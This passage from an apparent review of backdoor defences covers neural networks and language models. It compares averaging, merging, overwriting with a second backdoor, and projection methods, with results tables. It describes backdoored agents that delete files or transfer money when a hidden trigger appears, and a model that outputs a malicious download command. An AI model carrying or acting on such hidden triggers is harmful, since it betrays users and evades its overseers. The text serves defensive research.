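A small drop in accuracy can mean many more errors. On ImageNet100, TSC raised the error rate from 15.7% to 18.6%, which is about 18% more errors, and SAU raised it to 23.1%, about 47% more.

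Differences of a point or two between methods may not mean much. Mode connectivity repair lost 2.9 points of accuracy on the clean ImageNet100 network but gained 0.8 on the one where the label-consistent attack had failed, although the two networks should be nearly equivalent. Either the settings differed or results vary a lot between runs, and Peng and colleagues don't report repeated runs for these networks.

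Accuracy fell more for image encoders trained without labels. In six tests on encoders without backdoors, TSC lowered accuracy on the downstream task by 3.2 to 6.9 points, averaging 5.0. Mode connectivity repair lowered it by an average of 4.0 points and SSL-Cleanse by 5.6.

Neural Cleanse did not reduce clean accuracy because it first tests for a backdoor and leaves the network unchanged if it finds none. But this test can miss real backdoors. On 18 of the 36 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, Neural Cleanse cut attack success to 6% or less. On the other 18, clean accuracy barely changed and attack success remained between 33% and 99.6%, presumably because in most cases the test had found no backdoor.

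## Language models: averaging, overwriting and projecting out a backdoor

People usually make a language model for a particular job by fine-tuning a public base model. A defender who suspects a backdoor in the fine-tuned model may therefore have the base model's weights, and perhaps models that other people fine-tuned from the same base. Averaging uses those other models, and projection uses the base weights to isolate what fine-tuning changed. Overwriting needs neither, because the defender plants a second backdoor in the suspect model and then unlearns it.

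### Averaging with other models

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, average the suspect model's weights W_p with those of n − 1 other models:

W′ = (1/n)(W_p + W₁ + … + W_{n−1})

If W̄ is the average of the other models, the same formula reads

W′ = W_p + ((n − 1)/n)(W̄ − W_p)

so the merged model lies on the straight line from the suspect model to W̄. With one other model, it is halfway along. With five, the suspect model supplies only a sixth of the weights. The method involves no training and needs no clean data. Arora and colleagues explain it as a matter of numbers: every model has learned the ordinary task, but only one has learned this particular trigger.

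Their main tests used BERT models that label film review sentences as positive or negative. They trained one clean model and five backdoored ones, each with a different kind of trigger and a poisoning rate of 20%. The table shows attack success.

| Trigger | No repair | Merged with the clean model | Five backdoored models merged | All six merged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
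| Inserted sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of the target label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 93%, so there was no sign of a barrier between these models, although Kwok and colleagues had found barriers between some fine-tuned copies of BERT. The last column is the realistic floor, because with only two labels, a trigger that rewrites the sentence can make even a clean model choose the attacker's label.

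The other models don't have to be clean. Merging five backdoored models with different triggers worked better than merging one backdoored model with a clean one, presumably because each backdoored model's share fell from a half to a fifth. But averaging models that have the same backdoor would not dilute it.

The models must share an architecture and do the same task. Even then, the result depends on how each model was trained. Merging the rare-word model with a clean model trained on IMDB film reviews left attack success at 99.5%, while a clean model trained on Amazon reviews lowered it to 78%. Merging with three clean models, trained on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews, lowered attack success to 13% and clean accuracy by about 1.4 points. Averaging also worked poorly when the backdoored model had trained for nine epochs and the clean one for three, with the attack still succeeding 67% of the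 time. Longer training probably moves the weights further from the base model, so the change is still large after averaging halves it.

The method also worked on two models with 7 billion parameters, cutting the rare-word attack's success rate to 7% on Llama 2 and 5% on Mistral. It removed the backdoor less completely on QNLI, a question-answering dataset, where the average attack success rate on BERT was 26.5% after merging, compared with 15.4% for a clean model.

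### Merging models for different tasks

Developers also merge models trained for different tasks to get one model that does all of them. The dilution argument is much weaker in this case, because only one model has learned each task. A good merging method has to preserve what that model learned, which may include its backdoor.

In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged six versions of CLIP, each fine-tuned for a different image-classification task. Two of them had backdoors. With the best existing merging method, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time on those two tasks, and it became more successful on a task whose own model was clean. Part of the reason may be that task arithmetic, a common merging method, adds 0.3 times each model's change to the base weights, while a plain average of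 six models would add a sixth. Yang and colleagues proposed resetting suspicious weights to their base values, which lowered attack success by a further 2 to 10 points.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, instead train an extra model to cancel the backdoor. (They are not the designers of FT-SAM or BI-BAU.) If θ₀ is the base model, Δ_m the merged model's change from it and Δ_a the extra model's change, the repaired model is

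θ′ = θ₀ + (1 − α)Δ_m + αΔ_a

This is again a point on a straight line, from the merged model at α = 0 to the extra model at α = 1. The method, linear feature path minimization (LFPM), trains the extra model so that every point on the line resists the trigger:

1. Find a part of the feature space that the merged model does not need for correct classification, much as BTI-DBF does with its mask.
2. Learn a pattern that, when added to an image, changes this part of the features and leaves the rest alone.
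3. Fine-tune the base model on images with this pattern and their correct labels, measuring the loss on mixtures of its features and the merged model's features.

Step 3 mixes features instead of weights, which is cheaper. It relies on cross-task linearity, the observation that when two models share a base, mixing their weights gives roughly the same features as mixing their features. The error is at most

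½α(1 − α)λ_max‖δ‖²

where δ is the difference between the two models' weights and λ_max limits how sharply the features curve along the line. The approximation is therefore least reliable halfway along, and it gets worse quickly as the models move apart.

The tests merged six fine-tuned CLIP models, one of them from an attacker. The attacker either fine-tuned all the weights or used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Each cell gives average clean accuracy followed by attack success on the target task.

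| Repair | All weights fine-tuned | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% / 98.4% | 58.4% / 86.1% |
| SAU | 47.0% / 63.0% | 49.2% / 7.3% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 40.6% / 10.0% | 53.7% / 3.2% |
| Path-aware minimization | 46.7% / 4.4% | 52.2% / 3.1% |
| LFPM | 58.7% / 0.5% | 54.5% / 3.8% |

LFPM has a clear advantage only against the first attack, and its five-point loss of accuracy there is spread very unevenly across tasks. Four tasks lost three points or less, but accuracy fell from 62% to 46% on satellite images and from 43% to 33% on traffic signs. The repair data were ImageNet photographs, which don't look much like either. Two-stage symmetry connectivity had the same problem when Peng and colleagues repaired CLIP with MS-COCO.

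### Planting a second backdoor and unlearning it

A defender can't directly unlearn a backdoor without knowing its trigger, but can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and unlearn that one. This may also remove the original if both backdoors rely on enough of the same mechanisms in the model.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, a language model set up as an agent with tools such as email and file storage. The trigger was the user's location, an IP address range, the language of the request or a formal writing style. The attacker's actions included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money.

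In the first phase, they planted a backdoor, A, which worked almost every time its trigger appeared and never otherwise. In the second, they fine-tuned the model to learn a different backdoor, B, whose trigger the defender knows. The table shows what happened to A after the second phase, across 115 experiments.

| Outcome | Share | What A's trigger now does |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56% | sets off neither action |
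| Rerouted | 19% | sets off B's action |
| Persisted | 15% | still sets off A's action |
| Partly survived | 10% | sets off A's action occasionally |

Suppose A makes the agent leak a file when the user is in Reykjavik, and B makes it delete a folder when the user is in Miaoli. After rerouting, the agent deletes the folder when the user is in Reykjavik. If we tested only for the leaked file, we would wrongly conclude that the repair was complete. Trigger shifting can lead to the same mistake in image classifiers.

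When A and B had the same type of trigger, such as two locations, A was always either gone or rerouted. Huang and colleagues attribute this to A and B sharing the step that recognises the trigger, which training B attaches to a new action. But a defender who doesn't know A's trigger type can't choose B to match it.

In the third phase, they unlearned B by fine-tuning on examples where B's trigger appears and the agent behaves normally. This should also work on rerouted backdoors, since A's trigger now leads to the action that the training removes. One version taught the agent to ignore B's trigger and complete the user's task. A's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and performance on ordinary tasks fell by about four points. Another version taught the agent to point out the trigger and refuse the attacker's instruction, and A's success rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. Planting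 B alone erases more than half of the original backdoors, so the third phase accounts for only part of these results.

An attacker can make the method less reliable by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, planting B erased only 36% of them. Unlearning B then brought the original backdoors below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In another test, the defender knew one of the original triggers, and unlearning that backdoor directly also removed the others in 52 of 60 cases.

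These results probably overstate how well the method works. Every backdoor in the study made the agent announce the trigger before acting, with phrases like "Magic location detected!" and "Language trigger detected!" The announcements let the experimenters measure recognition separately from action, but they also gave A and B a common format, so unlearning one announcement followed by a harmful action may well weaken the others. A real attacker has no reason to use the defender's format or to make the agent announce anything.

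Huang and colleagues looked for traces of A inside a repaired model by estimating, at each layer, which words the model was most likely to output. The repaired model behaved normally when given A's trigger, but words related to the trigger still ranked among the top ten at some middle layers. This is only weak evidence that the backdoor could easily return, because similar words were prominent in the unrepaired model even when it was given a harmless IP address and behaved normally.

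### When the planted backdoor goes and the original stays

In 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues published backdoor purification via overwriting (BPO), a version of this defence for image classifiers. According to *Backdoor in the Loop*, BPO plants a backdoor, then trains the network to give correct answers again while removing many of its weights.

*Backdoor in the Loop* adapts BPO to a retriever, the model that chooses which documents a language model reads before it answers. The word "author" triggered the original backdoor, which promoted one irrelevant document. The experimenters spent five epochs planting a second backdoor and then two, five or ten epochs unlearning it. They tried two versions of the second backdoor, one whose trigger always led to the same document and one whose trigger led to a different wrong document for each question.

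The table gives answer quality as an F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer. A successful repair would raise the score on triggered inputs almost to the score on clean inputs.

| Retriever | HotpotQA, clean | HotpotQA, triggered | TriviaQA, clean | TriviaQA, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 57.0 | 28.1 | 71.2 | 48.7 |
| After BPO, one document | 56.0 | 26.0 | 71.0 | 48.0 |
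| After BPO, different documents | 53.6 | 27.5 | 70.6 | 47.7 |

The repair did not help with triggered questions, even though the planted backdoor behaved as intended. In the one-document version, the planted trigger brought up its document every time after the first stage and never after the second. A defender can check only the planted backdoor, so in this case the check would have wrongly suggested that the repair had worked.

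BPO was designed for supervised image tasks, so this test is not a fair evaluation of it, and the paper leaves a proper adaptation to later work. But in both this test and the agent study, unlearning nearly always eliminated B, while A sometimes survived. How well overwriting works depends on how much the two backdoors share, which the defender cannot measure.

### Deleting suspect directions

Projection edits the weights directly. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, apply it to models that answer questions about images. Fine-tuning such a model often changes only its adapter, here the small module that passes image features to the language model. Their method, OrthoPurify, compares the suspect adapter's change with the change that clean training would have produced:

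1. Subtract the public base weights from the suspect ones to get ΔW_bd = W_bd − W_pre.
2. Fine-tune the base weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples, and compute the change ΔW_pb in the same way.
3. For each change, use singular value decomposition to find the ten input directions on which it acts most strongly. Call these V_bd and V_pb.
4. Compute the angles between the two sets of directions. An angle near 0° means that both changes share a direction, and one near 90° means that only the suspect change has it.
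5. Collect the suspect directions with angles above 50° in a matrix D, and delete them:

W_pur = W_bd − ΔW_bd D Dᵀ

The columns of D are perpendicular unit vectors, so multiplying both sides by D gives W_pur D = W_bd D − ΔW_bd D = W_pre D. The repaired layer therefore gives the same output as the base model's layer for any input along a deleted direction.

The 50° threshold comes from a comparison with properly trained clean models. For six attacks, most of the angles were below 30° and one was above 70°. Deleting the outlying directions reduced attack success to about zero. Keeping only those directions of the change left a weak attack, so the backdoor depends on them but also on what the model learned for its ordinary task.

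OrthoPurify reduced attack success to 0% in all 24 main tests, which covered two models, two tasks and six attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left attack success above 83% for five of the six attacks when one of the models captioned images. The repairs Yang and colleagues compared with OrthoPurify left in place at least 93% of the energy in the suspect directions (the squared size of the weight change along them). This fits the earlier evidence that training on clean data mostly moves the weights in other directions.

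Ordinary performance usually held up or improved, but on one question-answering test the score fell from 70.2% to 61.4%. When OrthoPurify compared three directions instead of ten, several attacks still worked.

An attacker who knows the method can penalise any change outside the directions that clean training uses. Yang and colleagues tried this with the BadNets attack. When the penalty was weak enough for the backdoor to work, OrthoPurify removed it completely, but only after they lowered the threshold from 50° to 20°. They suggest that defenders use the lowest threshold that preserves ordinary performance.

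A similar method for language models doesn't require clean data for the suspect model's task. In *Plato's Form*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) train pairs of models with and without simulated backdoors and average the differences between them into prototype directions. They then weaken the parts of a suspect model's change that align with the closest prototype. They report attack success below 10% and a loss of less than 3% in ordinary performance. The method assumes that the unknown backdoor resembles the simulated ones.

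### Retuning purified adapters

These projection results all describe the model immediately after the repair. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) tested whether the backdoor comes back, using LoRA adapters for language models. A LoRA adapter adds a product of two thin matrices, BA, to a layer's frozen weights. In the main tests, B has only eight columns, so the adapter can change the layer's output in at most eight directions.

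Their own projection finds the direction u₁ in which the adapter's output changes most when someone adds a suffix to the prompt, and removes it from B:

B′ = (I − u₁u₁ᵀ)B

On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, the backdoor made the model respond to a code comment with a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. Across 20 suffixes, the projection cut attack success from 60% to 0%. The projection worked even when the suffixes used to find u₁ were polite phrases unrelated to the trigger, such as "thank you".

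The projection succeeds because almost any suffix gives a u₁ close to the adapter's strongest direction, whatever that direction does. For the same reason, the projection also damages clean adapters. One clean adapter had taught the model to give short answers of about 56 characters. After the projection, they averaged 119 characters, most of the way back to the base model's 141.

For the retuning test, Fu and Gao merged the purified adapter into the base model, attached an untrained adapter and fine-tuned it on five triggered examples. They used no clean examples, unlike Min and colleagues in their test on image classifiers. The table shows attack success on 12 held-out prompts, or 50 for the row marked with an asterisk. The last column shows the average training loss on the five examples during the first epoch.

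| Starting model | Before retuning | After one epoch | After two epochs | First-epoch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction removed from B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| One direction removed from both B and A* | 0% | 49% | 100% | 1.72 |
| Untouched base model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Clean adapter, 1,000 examples | 0% | 0% | 42% | 3.02 |

The untouched base model, which never had the backdoor, is the control for this table. Its attack success was still 0% after one epoch, so the purified model's jump to 100% shows that something of the backdoor remained. After two epochs, the base model also reached 100%. By then the five examples were enough to teach the backdoor from nothing, so a purified model's score at that point is not evidence that any of the original backdoor remained.

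The gap was smaller for a second backdoor, which produced a phishing message in Chinese. After one epoch, the purified model reached 100% and the base model reached 25%.

It is less clear what remained in the purified model. It might have retained part of the link between the trigger and the command, or only the command's text, which would also make the five examples easy to learn. Retuning with the old command and a new trigger would help separate these explanations.

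Removing more of the adapter got rid of the head start. Fu and Gao repeated the projection on both B and A, deleting a new direction each time. After one epoch of retuning, attack success was 100% with one or two rounds of projection, then 75%, 42%, 8% and 0% with three, four, five and six. Six rounds removed two thirds of B, measured by its norm, and the model then learned the backdoor about as slowly as the base model did. Deleting the whole adapter has the same effect and takes no analysis. A one-pass version that removes six directions also stopped the attack from returning in the first epoch on Qwen2.5-0.5B and a larger model in the same family, but on InternLM2.5-1.8B the attack still returned to 100% after one epoch.

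Fu and Gao therefore added a second stage, which fills the deleted directions with parts of a clean adapter. In a larger test with 50 prompts, attack success was 1% after one epoch and 43% after two. But the clean adapter accounts for about 98% of the combined adapter's squared weight change, and it did just as well alone, with 42% attack success after two epochs. A defender who had such an adapter could use it and discard the suspect one. With a weaker clean adapter, trained on 100 examples, attack success was 5% after one epoch and 81% after two.

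The other projection methods in the comparison also failed the first-epoch test, and attack success returned to between 92% and 100%. The comparison did not include OrthoPurify, which uses a clean reference to choose up to ten directions to delete from each weight matrix. It may therefore leave less of the backdoor behind than a projection that removes only one direction. But it edits only the input side of the weight change, and Fu and Gao had to remove several directions from both sides before the head start disappeared.
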